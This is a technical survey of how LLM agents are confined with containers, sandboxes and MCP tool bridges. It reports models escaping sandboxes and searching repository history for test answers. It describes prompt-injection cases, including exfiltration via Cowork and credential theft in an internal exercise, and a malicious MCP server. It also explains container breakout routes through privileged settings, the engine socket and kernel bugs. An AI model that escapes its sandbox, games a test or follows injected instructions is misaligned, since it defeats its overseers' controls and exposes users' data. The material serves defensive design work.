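# Containers and tool bridges for LLM agents: isolation, lifecycle, persistent state and security claims

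## Agents, tools and containers: the background

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again, until the task ends. Agents write software, administer servers and maintain databases by running commands on real machines. Developers often confine those commands to a container, a group of processes with its own view of files and network. The agent reaches everything outside the container through a tool bridge, the component that presents tools to the agent and carries calls and results across the container's boundary. Security depends as much on what the bridge lets through as on the container. On a long task, it also depends on what state persists from one day to the next.

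### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how, without tools, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, such as opening the calendar or running the pipeline. In an agent, a program called the harness takes the user's place. It calls the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and returns the results.

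Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, which in Bolin's example is to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model replies with either a final message or a structured request for a tool call. In the example, it requests a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the tool call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

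The model never acts on the machine directly in this process. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, that the harness must validate and dispatch a proposed call before it is executed, and can reject it. Ordinary software outside the model can therefore enforce limits on an agent, whatever the model proposes.

The loop also mixes text from different origins. The model's only information about the current task is its context, the text that the harness supplies with each request. This context includes the user's instructions alongside the contents of files the agent has read. Codex labels some items with roles that indicate how much weight the model should give them. The model has been trained to follow such labels, but nothing forces it to.

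### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

A tool is an operation that the harness offers to the model, with a name, a short description and a schema that lists the inputs. Codex's shell tool, for example, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. A shell tool lets the agent do most of what a person can do at a terminal. Other tools do only one thing, such as returning a weather forecast.

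Son (2026) recounts in *Governed MCP* that each agent framework used to define its own tool interface, so a tool's author had to write a separate adapter for each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, replaced these interfaces with a common message format. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools, and the harness contains a client that talks to it. The specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the exchange. The client requests the server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas, which the harness can place in the model's context. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result. If the call fails, say because the model gave a departure date in the past, the result includes an error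 flag and an explanation, and the client should pass both to the model so it can correct the arguments and retry.

The version of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, and a server cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next. A server that has to keep something open between calls, such as a database transaction, returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. The main MCP software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

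The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the format of a tool call but leaves the software on either side to determine whether the call should happen. The MCP specification describes tools as arbitrary code execution and calls for explicit user consent before any call, but it also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. A harness that never prompts the user can still exchange well-formed messages with a server.

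### Why commands on a host are dangerous

The host is the machine that runs the containers. If an agent works directly on the host, its commands normally have the rights of the account that started the harness. On a developer's laptop, that account can usually read source code, saved passwords and cloud keys, and can open network connections. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on undoing agents' actions, lists typical accidents in which an agent deletes needed files, installs the wrong packages or writes incorrect data to a database. Ordinary scripts can do the same things. In Guo and colleagues' view, agents differ because they write and execute their commands without human review, so they may break a production system before the user notices.

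One safeguard is to ask the user to approve each command, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that users approved about 93% of the prompts, and it concluded that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most commands a coding agent proposes may well be harmless. But approval that is nearly always granted is weak protection against the rare command that should be stopped. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that allows writes only inside the working directory and denies network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent could run most commands within those limits without asking.

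### Containers, images, mounts and sandboxes

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network. Its file system looks like that of a complete machine, and programs inside it ordinarily cannot see the host's other files or programs. A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so it is lighter than a virtual machine but less strongly isolated.

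An image is the stored set of files from which a container starts. For a coding agent, it typically holds a basic operating system, a compiler and the project's test tools. Two containers created from the same image start with identical files, then diverge as the programs inside them write and delete files. Those changes are stored with the container and do not alter the image. The harness usually creates a container from an image, runs the agent's commands in it and removes it when the task ends.

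A mount makes a directory or storage volume from the host visible inside the container. With a writable mount, the agent works on the original files, so deleting a file in the container deletes it from the host. A read-only mount lets the agent read files but not change them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, adds an intermediate mode in which the agent can read and write files but not delete them. Mounted files remain after the container is removed.

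A sandbox is any environment that restricts what the code inside it can reach, and a container is one way to build it. Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox for each of three products: a hardened container on its own servers for code that runs in claude.ai, operating-system restrictions on processes for Claude Code, and a full virtual machine for Cowork. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the Claude Code sandbox as two boundaries, one around files and one around the network. A sandbox restricts only the code that runs inside it. For example, Codex's sandbox covers its built-in shell tool, but Bolin notes that it does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

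### A coding agent on a task of several days

Suppose an online retailer wants to change how its billing application stores customer addresses, and a developer gives the job to a coding agent. The agent's commands run in a container, with the application's repository (its source code and change history) mounted writable. The agent also has access to two other tools through a tool bridge. It uses a mail tool to send colleagues questions and read their replies, and a database tool to inspect the customer records and convert them to the new format.

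The work takes several days. The agent edits code, runs tests, waits for an answer from the accounts department, converts a batch of records and finds that some old addresses don't fit. The container may stop overnight and start again in the morning. Persistent state is whatever has to survive these interruptions, including edited files, the record of the conversation and the agent's notes on which batches it has converted. The converted records are persistent too, but they are stored in the company's database, so deleting the container does not undo the conversion.

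### Three sources of harm

An agent can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. For example, it might misread a column name and overwrite the delivery addresses of several thousand customers. A container does not prevent this, because the damage happens in the database, through a tool the agent was supposed to use. Such mistakes can also expose data. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security and safety in MCP, gives the example of a model that gets a tool's parameters wrong and so puts sensitive data in a public log. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but Anthropic reports that they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test.

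Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which the model follows text in a document, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction. For example, an outsider might send the agent an email that includes a request to look up a list of customers and mail it to a given address. If the agent complies, its database and mail tools both work as designed. A sound tool can also deliver hostile text. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and still loads a poisoned README into the model's context. Training reduces the risk but does not remove it. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them. Someone who can write to an agent's inbox for several days is closer to the second situation.

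The fault may also lie in the tool. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, includes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the agent into exposing WhatsApp messages. The server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use, so a review on the first day would have found nothing. A tool can also be badly built without being malicious. The same guidance describes a GitHub server whose users gave it blanket access to act for them, which allowed private material to end up in public repositories. In the billing example, a database tool would have this kind of flaw if it accepted any command when it should accept only address changes.

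The cases overlap, since a malicious tool often does damage by injecting text into the agent's context, but they need different remedies. Backups and narrow permissions limit the damage from an honest error. Injection is less harmful when an agent that reads strangers' mail cannot send data to strangers. A malicious tool needs its own sandbox because it runs outside the agent's container.

Anthropic instead sorts risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. This division adds the careless or hostile user and groups injection with conventional attacks. A user can also pass on an attacker's instructions unknowingly. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of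 25 runs.

### What a security claim has to state

A security claim states that a named adversary cannot cause a named harm, under a stated configuration and for a stated period. "The sandbox is secure" specifies none of these, and it can be true in one sense even when the user's data is stolen. In Cowork, for example, a malicious file in a user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox's network rules had to allow. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic comments that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The virtual machine had kept the agent away from the rest of the computer, as intended.

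A testable claim for the billing agent would be roughly that an outsider who can send mail to the agent, but who controls neither the tools nor the host, cannot cause customer records to reach anyone outside the company during the five-day task. The claim assumes that the mail tool delivers only to company addresses and that the container has no network access except through the bridge. A tester can play the outsider by sending hostile messages and checking whether any record gets out. One successful attack refutes the claim, but failed attempts support it only as far as the tester was skilled and persistent.

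The claim does not cover a malicious database tool, which would be a different adversary, or deleted records, which would be a different harm. If the developer adds a web search tool on the third day, the claim no longer applies, because the configuration has changed and a search query can carry data out. If the agent copies some records into a test file in the repository during the five days, and a colleague publishes the repository a month later, the harm occurs after the period the claim covers.

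Son's Governed MCP is a gateway, built into an experimental operating system, that checks agents' tool calls before they take effect. Son treats the agent itself, whether compromised or misled, as the attacker, and excludes attacks on the operating system's kernel, among other things. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths from agent to system. The revised version counts 59 paths and discloses that 6 of them reach system resources without passing any check. The new figures are more useful because another researcher can go through the 59 paths and dispute the count, though so far they rest on Son's own tests of Son's own system. Son also states that the log that reveals tampering with past records is a continuous chain only until the machine restarts, when a new chain begins. A task that lasts several days may well be interrupted by a restart, and its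 records would then be split between chains.

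## How a bridge connects tools to an isolated container

The security claim about the billing agent assumes that its container reaches the outside world only through the tool bridge. Whether that holds depends on how the bridge attaches each tool and where the tool's program runs. The agent's mail tool is an MCP server with one operation for reading the agent's mailbox and another for sending mail. Before the agent can use it, the bridge must register the server, obtain and start its software, match up its file paths and publish its operations to the model.

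### Attaching a tool

Registration adds the server to the tools that the bridge may offer. *AgentCPM-Explore* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentDock, a system for training and running web-research agents. Every tool in AgentDock is an MCP server in its own Docker container. A configuration file records each tool's details and version, and a schema defines its parameters and the format of its results. MCPManager, which manages the containers, needs only an image, the network port the server listens on, and resource limits such as four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. It then gives the tool an address that stays the same when the container restarts or moves to another port. Before agents use the tools, AgentDock tests them for malformed interfaces, wrong outputs and slow responses. A malicious server that behaves well at first, like the one in the NSA's WhatsApp demonstration,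 could pass these tests.

The bridge next needs the server's code and libraries, usually as an image. Docker's open-source gateway (Docker, 2025) can verify an image's signature before using it. A valid signature shows who published the image and that nobody has altered it since, but the publisher may still have written bad code. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrantBox, a test environment for studying how agents use their permissions. GrantBox keeps one prepared image with common programming languages and downloads each server's source code into it. This avoids building an image for every tool, but two test runs may use different code unless the download address points to a fixed version.

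The server can start at registration or at the first call. Docker's gateway waits for a call and starts the container if it isn't already running, which saves memory but delays the first user. AgentDock starts tools in advance if it expects a task to need them. A running process may still be unable to answer, so GrantBox also requests each server's tool list periodically and restarts a server that fails. Mixed protocol versions can also make a tool seem to hang. A client that supports both old and new versions of MCP may begin with a test request, which some older servers never answer, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. The client then waits for the full time limit before it falls back to the old version.

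The same file path can refer to different files, or to nothing, on either side of a container boundary. Suppose the billing agent writes a list of faulty addresses to `/workspace/faulty.csv` and asks the mail tool to attach it. If the mail server runs in its own container, that path doesn't exist there. The developer can mount the same directory in both containers, or the agent can send the file's contents as an argument. GrantBox translates the paths of programs, configuration files and working directories automatically. In OpenAI's toolkit for agents that work in sandboxes, the developer lists the starting files in a manifest and must give their paths relative to the workspace. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* documentation, the same manifest then works on a laptop, in a Docker container and at a hosting company.

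Finally, the bridge requests the server's tool list and passes all or part of it to the harness. In Docker's example, a gateway offers only four tools from two servers, one for web search and one for Wikipedia. The retailer could include the tools for reading and sending mail and leave out one that deletes it. Leaving out a tool restricts the agent only if the gateway also refuses calls to it, since a model can guess the tool's name or find it in a document.

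### Why a local server needs a proxy

Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers communicate through standard input and standard output, the text streams that an operating system gives to each program it starts. The MCP specification calls this transport stdio. The client launches the server as a child process, writes each message as one line to its input and reads the replies from its output. The server needs no network address, and only the program that launched it has access to the other ends of these streams. An agent on another machine therefore cannot contact the server, and neither can an agent in a container if the server runs outside it.

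A transport proxy solves this by running next to the server. The proxy launches the server, connects to its standard input and output, and listens on a network port. When a request arrives, the proxy writes it to the server's input, reads the reply with the same identifier and sends it back to the client. The messages need little translation. As Model Context Protocol (2026) points out, only starting and stopping the process depends on standard streams, and the same line-by-line format works over any reliable two-way connection. Most of the proxy's work is managing the server as its parent process, which includes detecting when the server has died and restarting it. The streams are also easy to corrupt. If a library inside the mail server prints a progress message to standard output, the proxy receives a line that isn't a valid MCP message.

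GrantBox runs its proxy inside the container with the servers, so that a manager outside can reach all of them over HTTP. *MCP Bridge* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2025) goes further and replaces MCP on the client's side with ordinary HTTP requests. A phone app or browser page, which cannot launch local programs, can then call a tool by sending the tool's arguments to a URL that contains the server's identifier and the tool's name.

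Ahmadi and colleagues measured latency on a single computer, so their figures exclude network delay. Their proxy added 1.07 to 1.64 milliseconds to a call, compared with a direct connection that stayed open. Each call took 5.0 to 6.7 milliseconds when it launched a new server, and 1.6 to 2.6 milliseconds through the proxy. The paper reports that the proxy was 2.5 to 4.3 times faster, but the figures in its table support only about 2.2 to 3.4 times. Starting the proxy and four servers from nothing took 8.7 seconds. The extra milliseconds hardly matter for an agent that waits a second or more for each model reply, but a cold start in the middle of a task is noticeable.

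A stdio server normally has one client, the program that launched it, but a proxy such as MCP Bridge can let many clients share one long-running server process. A server written for a single local user may not keep one client's notes or open files separate from another's. Sharing the proxy also slowed responses, from an average of about 2 milliseconds to 43 when 50 clients sent requests at once, though no request failed.

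MCP Bridge assigns each tool one of three risk levels. It runs low-risk calls immediately and high-risk calls in a Docker container. For a medium-risk call, it stores the request and returns a confirmation token, and it runs the tool only when the client sends the token back. In a test, a directory listing took 4.6 milliseconds without confirmation and 8.2 with it, and MCP Bridge rejected a reused token. Ahmadi and colleagues didn't time the Docker level. Confirmation depends on the client to ask the user, because the token goes to the client program. The sample client asks before it returns the token, but another client could return it automatically, and MCP Bridge could not detect this.

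The word "bridge" has another meaning in research on training agents. In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "Bridge" for the adapter between an agent and the program that runs a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They wrote seven, for environments that include a text adventure, a web browser and code repositories in Docker containers. Each Bridge gives the agent the same basic interface, so the rest of the system does not depend on which environment is running. For the code repositories, the Bridge runs each command as a new process in the container, so edited files persist between commands but directory changes and shell variables do not. This kind of Bridge plays no part in deciding what an agent may do.

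### One call to the mail tool

On the third day, the billing agent finds addresses without a postcode and decides to ask the accounts department about them. The harness wraps the model's tool call in a request. Model Context Protocol (2026) published sample calls for the July 2026 revision, and a mail request in that format would look roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
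Mcp-Name: send_mail
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "send_mail",
   "arguments": {
     "to": "accounts@retailer.example",
     "subject": "Addresses without a postcode",
     "body": "Batch 12 has 340 of these. Convert or hold?"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
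     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The lines at the top are HTTP headers, and two of them repeat the method and the tool's name from the body. A gateway can use these two to route the request without reading the body. Servers must reject a request if its headers and body don't match. Without that rule, a caller could put `read_mail` in the header and `send_mail` in the body to get past a gateway that checks only headers. A stdio server never receives the headers, so the proxy in front of it must compare them with the body.

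The documentation for Docker's *MCP Gateway* describes what happens next. The gateway finds the server that offers the tool, starts its container if necessary, adds any credentials the server needs, applies the security restrictions and forwards the request. The agent's message therefore contains no mail password. If the server uses stdio, the proxy writes the body to its input as a single line. The mail server hands the message to the company's mail system and replies:

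```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Accepted, message 5512"}]}}
```

The reply goes back through the proxy and the gateway to the harness, which adds the text to the model's context. The identifier 7 links the reply to the request. The base specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a result type in every reply. Here the type is "complete", which means that the tool has finished. The mail system has only accepted the message, and the accounts department may not have seen it yet. Their answer is not part of this call, so the agent has to read the mailbox later. A server that needs more information, such as the user's confirmation of the recipient, can instead return the type "input_required". The client collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached, so no connection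 has to stay open while the user decides.

The reply can be lost after the tool has done its work. If the mail system accepts a message but the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the harness gets only a timeout, which doesn't show whether the mail went out. AgentDock's servers time out after 120 seconds and its clients after 180, so a client normally receives the server's error before it gives up. AgentDock also repeats failed searches up to three times. An extra search does little harm, but repeating a mail call in the same way could send the accounts department the question twice. For mail, the bridge should leave the retry to the agent, which can check the sent folder first, or the server should detect repeated requests. AgentDock can also send a call to a similar tool when every copy of the original is down. This is useful for web search, but with mail or customer records it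 would give the data to a program that the developer may not have chosen to handle them.

### Where the harness and the tools run

The developer's choice of which of these programs share a container affects what a crash interrupts and what a hostile command can reach. The simplest arrangement puts the harness and all its tools in one container. The developer has only one container to start and remove, calls between the harness and tools don't cross a network, and a container crash stops both. But the agent's shell commands then run next to the program meant to control them. If both use the same account, a command can read the harness's settings, alter its logs, stop it, or access the code that asks for approval. OpenAI describes this arrangement as convenient for prototypes but warns that it puts orchestration and model-directed work inside the same boundary. The harness also has to call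 the model from inside the container, which requires a network route to the model's provider. In the Cowork theft, the agent followed the attacker's instructions and sent the user's files out over such a route.

OpenAI's sandbox agents can instead keep the harness outside the sandbox, leaving only the shell and the files inside. The harness runs the agent loop, calls the model, handles approvals and keeps the audit log on the developer's own infrastructure. The sandbox runs commands with a few mounts and narrow credentials, so a command that takes over the sandbox cannot rewrite the audit log or approve its own next step. The harness still has to treat everything it receives from the sandbox as untrusted, because command output goes straight into the model's context. The developer can switch between a temporary workspace on a laptop, a Docker container and a hosting company without changing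 the agent's definition, so the definition alone doesn't show how well isolated the commands are.

Separating the harness from the shell creates failures that don't occur when both run in a single container. The harness may send a command before the sandbox is ready, or lose the connection while a command is running. If the sandbox restarts during the billing agent's tests, the conversation record still describes a test server that no longer exists, and the agent may spend several steps looking for a fault in the code. The harness can reduce this problem by checking the sandbox after each reconnection, but it must be able to detect that a restart took place.

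A gateway with one container per tool also separates the tools from each other. The mail server and the database server can use different versions of the same library, and a crash in one leaves the other running. A malicious mail server cannot read the repository or the database password unless someone mounts or passes them to it. But the retailer has to trust the gateway a great deal, because it receives every message and manages the credentials for every tool. If the gateway stops, the agent loses all its tools. AgentDock handles part of the reliability problem by running several copies of busy tools and removing the ones that fail. Problems outside the containers, in connections to foreign search engines and websites, were the most common cause of its failed calls. Chen and colleagues report that better routing raised the success rate of cross-border requests from about 70% to over 95%.

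AgentDock claims "complete isolation across tools" but reports no attempt to break from one tool into another. Its containers all join one virtual private network, where each has a fixed address. Separate containers keep the tools' files and libraries apart, but the network's rules determine whether the mail server could connect to the database server. GrantBox instead runs its servers together in one container. A tester can reset them all in one step after an attack, but a compromised server may be able to interfere with the others.

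The remaining option is to run tools directly on the host, as desktop applications usually do with local MCP servers. A file server launched by Claude Desktop, for example, runs on the user's machine. File paths match, nobody has to build an image, and the tool can use the programs and logins already there. Docker lists the drawbacks as installation, dependencies, updates and security risks. A host tool has the rights of the account that launched it, and the agent's container does not limit it. If the billing agent's shell is in a container but a file server on the host can read the developer's home directory, an injected instruction can lead the agent to read files through the server that are inaccessible from the shell. MCP Bridge runs its low-risk and medium-risk tools this way, as ordinary processes on the proxy's machine, so whoever assigns the risk levels decides which tools have any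 isolation.

These arrangements can be combined. The retailer could keep the harness on its own server, run the shell in a container, and put the mail and database tools in two more containers behind a gateway. That would protect the approvals and credentials from the agent's commands, but it would add several connections that can each fail. Developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, decided that this kind of protection did not justify the added points of failure.

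### The OpenHands redesign

Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, explain why they rebuilt the system after about 18 months. The original version, V0, assumed that every tool call would run in a Docker sandbox. The agent and its tools ran in separate processes, and each kept its own record of the conversation's state. If the sandbox crashed, the agent could continue with an outdated record of files and processes. If the agent crashed, the sandbox could continue without it. Either case could corrupt the session. When users shared an application, one user's agent could also exhaust the container's resources by visiting many web pages and taking oversized screenshots, and so crash other users' agents.

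Mandatory sandboxing also made it hard to run tools locally. In the developers' view, MCP assumes that an agent can act on the local machine with direct access to files, credentials and the code editor. To support this, they added exceptions to V0 and wrote second versions of its tools and MCP code, which later diverged from the sandboxed versions. Settings had spread across more than 140 fields and 2,800 lines of code, and two runs with identical parameters could behave differently.

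Version 1 (V1) makes the sandbox optional. By default, the agent and its tools run in a single process on the user's machine, with the risks of host placement. A developer can isolate them by adding a Docker workspace to the program, without changing the rest of the code. The client then sends the agent's configuration to a server inside the container. That server runs the whole loop, including the model calls and the tools, and streams a record of each step back to the client. In hosted use, V1 still has a sandbox, and the main difference from V0 is that the harness now runs inside it.

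V1 also changed how the agent stores its state. The definitions of the agent, its model and its tools are now fixed once created, and everything that changes belongs to a single conversation state. This state consists of a small file of current settings and an append-only log. Each user message, tool call and result is logged as an event in its own file. To resume a conversation, the program loads the settings, replays the events in order and looks for a tool call that has no recorded result. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, V1 sends a summary in place of the older events but keeps the originals in the log.

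Wang and colleagues measured how much time the log adds by replaying 433 recorded conversations with 39,870 events. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds. They write that recovery after a crash took less than 20 milliseconds even for the longest conversation, but their table gives 32.1 milliseconds for that case. The smaller figure fits only the replay without the search for unfinished calls. Either recovery time is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply. The log restores the harness's record of the conversation but doesn't show what happened outside it. If the billing agent's container crashes just after a mail call, the log will contain a call without a result, and the agent has to check whether the message was sent.

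The two versions served users side by side for 15 days. The developers collected errors from the logs of failed conversations and left out those caused by model providers. V0 produced 78.0 errors per thousand conversations and V1 produced 30.0, a reduction of 61%. The main error types were quite different:

| Errors per 1,000 conversations | V0 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed authentication between harness and sandbox | 43.0 | 0 |
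| Sandbox not ready when the harness called it | 18.8 | 0 |
| Lost connections and timeouts | 3.1 | 0 |
| Errors in the new toolkit's own code | not applicable | 29.7 |
| All errors attributed to the system | 78.0 | 30.0 |

### How much of the improvement is due to placement

The 61% figure compares two complete systems, so it does not measure the effect of moving the harness alone. V1 also had a new way of storing state, new configuration code and a new tool system. Both versions ran during the same 15 days, so a general network outage would probably have affected both. But Wang and colleagues don't describe randomly assigning users to versions. If V1 attracted people with shorter or simpler tasks, their conversations would have had fewer chances to fail.

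The types of error provide better evidence about placement than the total does. The first three rows of the table add up to 64.9 errors per thousand conversations, all of which arose on the connection between V0's harness and its sandbox. V1 has no such connection, so these errors cannot occur in it, whoever its users are. If the move had removed these errors and changed nothing else, V0's rate would have fallen by 83%, from 78.0 to 13.1. This estimate is rough because a conversation that failed at authentication might otherwise have met another error later.

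V1's actual rate was higher than 13.1 because the new code introduced faults. Most of them came from one bug in the code that shortens long conversations. The bug appeared when the developers added support for a model provider's extended reasoning, and they have since fixed it. It was unrelated to where the harness ran, so the 61% combines a large gain that could be due to placement with a loss that had other causes.

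Even the 83% reflects how V0 implemented the separation, and a better-built separation might cause far fewer errors. Authentication between two programs can work reliably, and a harness can wait until the sandbox reports that it is ready, so OpenHands might have removed many of the 64.9 errors by repairing the connection. To measure the effect of separation when both versions are well built, the developers would have to run the same V1 code with the harness inside the container for some randomly chosen conversations and outside it for the rest. They would also have to count failures from the user's side, because if a container crashes with the harness in it, there may be no program left to record the error, and a comparison of logged errors would then favour the single container.

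Agent performance gives little reason to prefer either version. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real software faults, both versions solved 68.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, V1 solved 72.8% and V0 64.6%, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to V1's support for extended reasoning.

The move has a security drawback that none of these figures measure. V1 can rate the risk of each tool call and pause for the user's approval, but in a hosted setup this check runs in the same container as the commands it is meant to control. The built-in version also has the model rate its own calls, so an injected instruction that misleads the model may also lower the rating. OpenAI's advice to keep approvals and audit logs outside the sandbox addresses the first weakness, but it brings back the kind of connection that caused most of V0's errors. For the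 billing agent, which reads mail from strangers and can change customer records, a failed connection that someone can retry is probably a smaller risk than keeping the check inside the container.

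## What a container isolates and what it leaves shared

If the retailer runs the billing agent's shell in a container, the host's Linux kernel has to keep the shell's commands inside it. Linux has no single feature for this, so a container engine such as Docker starts ordinary processes and applies several kernel mechanisms to them, each restricting a different kind of access. A developer can weaken or disable one mechanism while the container keeps working normally.

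### What each Linux mechanism blocks

Namespaces give a container its own view of files, processes and network. For example, an agent in the container cannot stop a program on the host because that program has no process number inside the container. Namespaces do not limit how much of the machine a process uses. Containers on the same host also still share some things, including most kernel settings and the time of day. Anything a developer mounts into a container is visible inside it.

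Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a set of processes can use, and how many processes it can start. If a faulty test in the billing application starts new processes endlessly, the kernel stops creating them once the container reaches its process limit, and other containers keep running. Cgroups don't restrict which files a process can read or where it can send them. The resource limits also apply only if someone sets them. By default, Docker lets a container use as much memory as the host can supply.

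Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into about forty capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading new code into the kernel. Docker withholds most of them from root inside a container, so the agent can install a package as root but cannot change the host's clock. Withholding capabilities does not restrict anything an ordinary account may do, such as reading its own files or opening a network connection. Capabilities also differ greatly in scope, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many administrative operations that granting it removes much of the protection.

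A system-call filter restricts the requests that a process can make to the kernel. Programs use system calls, of which Linux has several hundred, to open files, start other programs and send data. Linux's filter, seccomp, checks each call against a list of rules before the kernel carries it out. Docker's default list blocks calls that ordinary programs rarely need, which leaves less kernel code open to attack. The filter can check which call a program makes, but it cannot read a file name passed as an argument, so it cannot allow access to one file and forbid access to another. According to the gVisor project, which develops an open-source sandbox that isolates containers more strongly, a meaningful filter has to be written for a particular program, because one that suits most programs has to expose most of the kernel. A coding agent may run any compiler, package manager or test tool, so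 its filter has to be permissive.

User mapping gives a process different identities inside and outside the container. A process can be root inside, able to install packages there, while the host's kernel treats it as an account with no special rights. Without mapping, root in the container is also root on the host, and only the other mechanisms restrict it. Docker does not map users by default. Its rootless mode does, but the host needs some preparation first, according to *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a lighter kind of sandbox. Mapping limits the damage after many kinds of breakout because the escaped process has few rights on the host, but it does not protect a mounted directory that the outside account can write to. Mapping also lets ordinary users reach kernel code that only root could use before, and some of that code has had security flaws.

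### Why the shared kernel matters

Confined programs make system calls to the same kernel that enforces these restrictions. The gVisor project describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise." The kernel's memory records each process's namespaces and capabilities. If a bug in a permitted system call lets a program alter that memory, the program can remove all its restrictions at once. The five mechanisms are therefore not independent layers of protection against a kernel bug, although the filter may happen to block the call that contains the bug.

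gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux bug that let a program take control of memory belonging to the system. Flaws in the system-call interface are easy to fix, but they are also the most common kind that attackers exploit. The defence against a known flaw is to update the host. Rebuilding the container's image with the newest packages doesn't help, because the container does not run on a kernel from the image. On a Mac, Docker runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so they share that machine's kernel, and a breakout leads there first.

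A container's configuration can let an attacker take control of the host without a kernel bug. Docker's privileged setting gives a container every capability and access to the host's devices, and switches off the default system-call filter. Namespaces stay in place, so the container looks normal from inside, but its root user has nearly the same power over the machine as root on the host. Developers sometimes use this setting when a tool fails because it lacks a single permission, but granting only that permission is safer.

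Access to the container engine's control socket has a similar effect. The socket is a file through which programs send commands to the engine, and a developer might mount it so that the billing agent can start a test database. The engine normally runs as root on the host and can create containers with any settings, so a program that can command it has root's authority, however strictly its own container confines it. Mounting the socket read-only does not prevent this, because that setting protects the file without limiting the commands sent through it. The retailer could instead have the harness start the database, or give the agent a separate engine inside a virtual machine.

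*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that frontier models reliably break out of containers with common misconfigurations. A later update reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturates the public set of tasks. The researchers inserted a known flaw into every task, so the results do not show whether models can escape a patched and correctly configured container.

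### Adding a second kernel: gVisor and microVMs

In a gVisor sandbox, programs never call the host's kernel directly. A component called the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary program on the host, handles every system call from the container. It reimplements Linux's system-call interface in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. When a program in the container asks for its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without involving the host. To read a mounted file, the Sentry may make its own system call to the host, but it never forwards the program's call. A strict filter limits the Sentry to a short list of host calls. Under some settings, it cannot open host files itself and gets them from a helper process called the Gofer.

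To reach the host, an attacker would have to exploit the Sentry and then the host's kernel, through the few calls the Sentry may make. The two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to exist in both. The retailer would still have to trust the Sentry, the Gofer and the host kernel, which also enforces the cgroup limits. It would also have to trust the container engine, since a fault in the engine could start a container without gVisor. gVisor does not stop side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out other programs' secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor.

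Programs in the container cannot use kernel features that the Sentry lacks, and gVisor's developers deliberately leave out specialised file systems and device functions. Wang and Zheng see this as a problem for build tools, which can depend on small details of how the kernel behaves.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes one such system, which Amazon uses in Lambda, its service for running customers' code. Firecracker was an attempt to combine the security of virtual machines with the low overhead of containers. Brooker (2020) recounts that the usual view had been that cloud companies must choose between the two.

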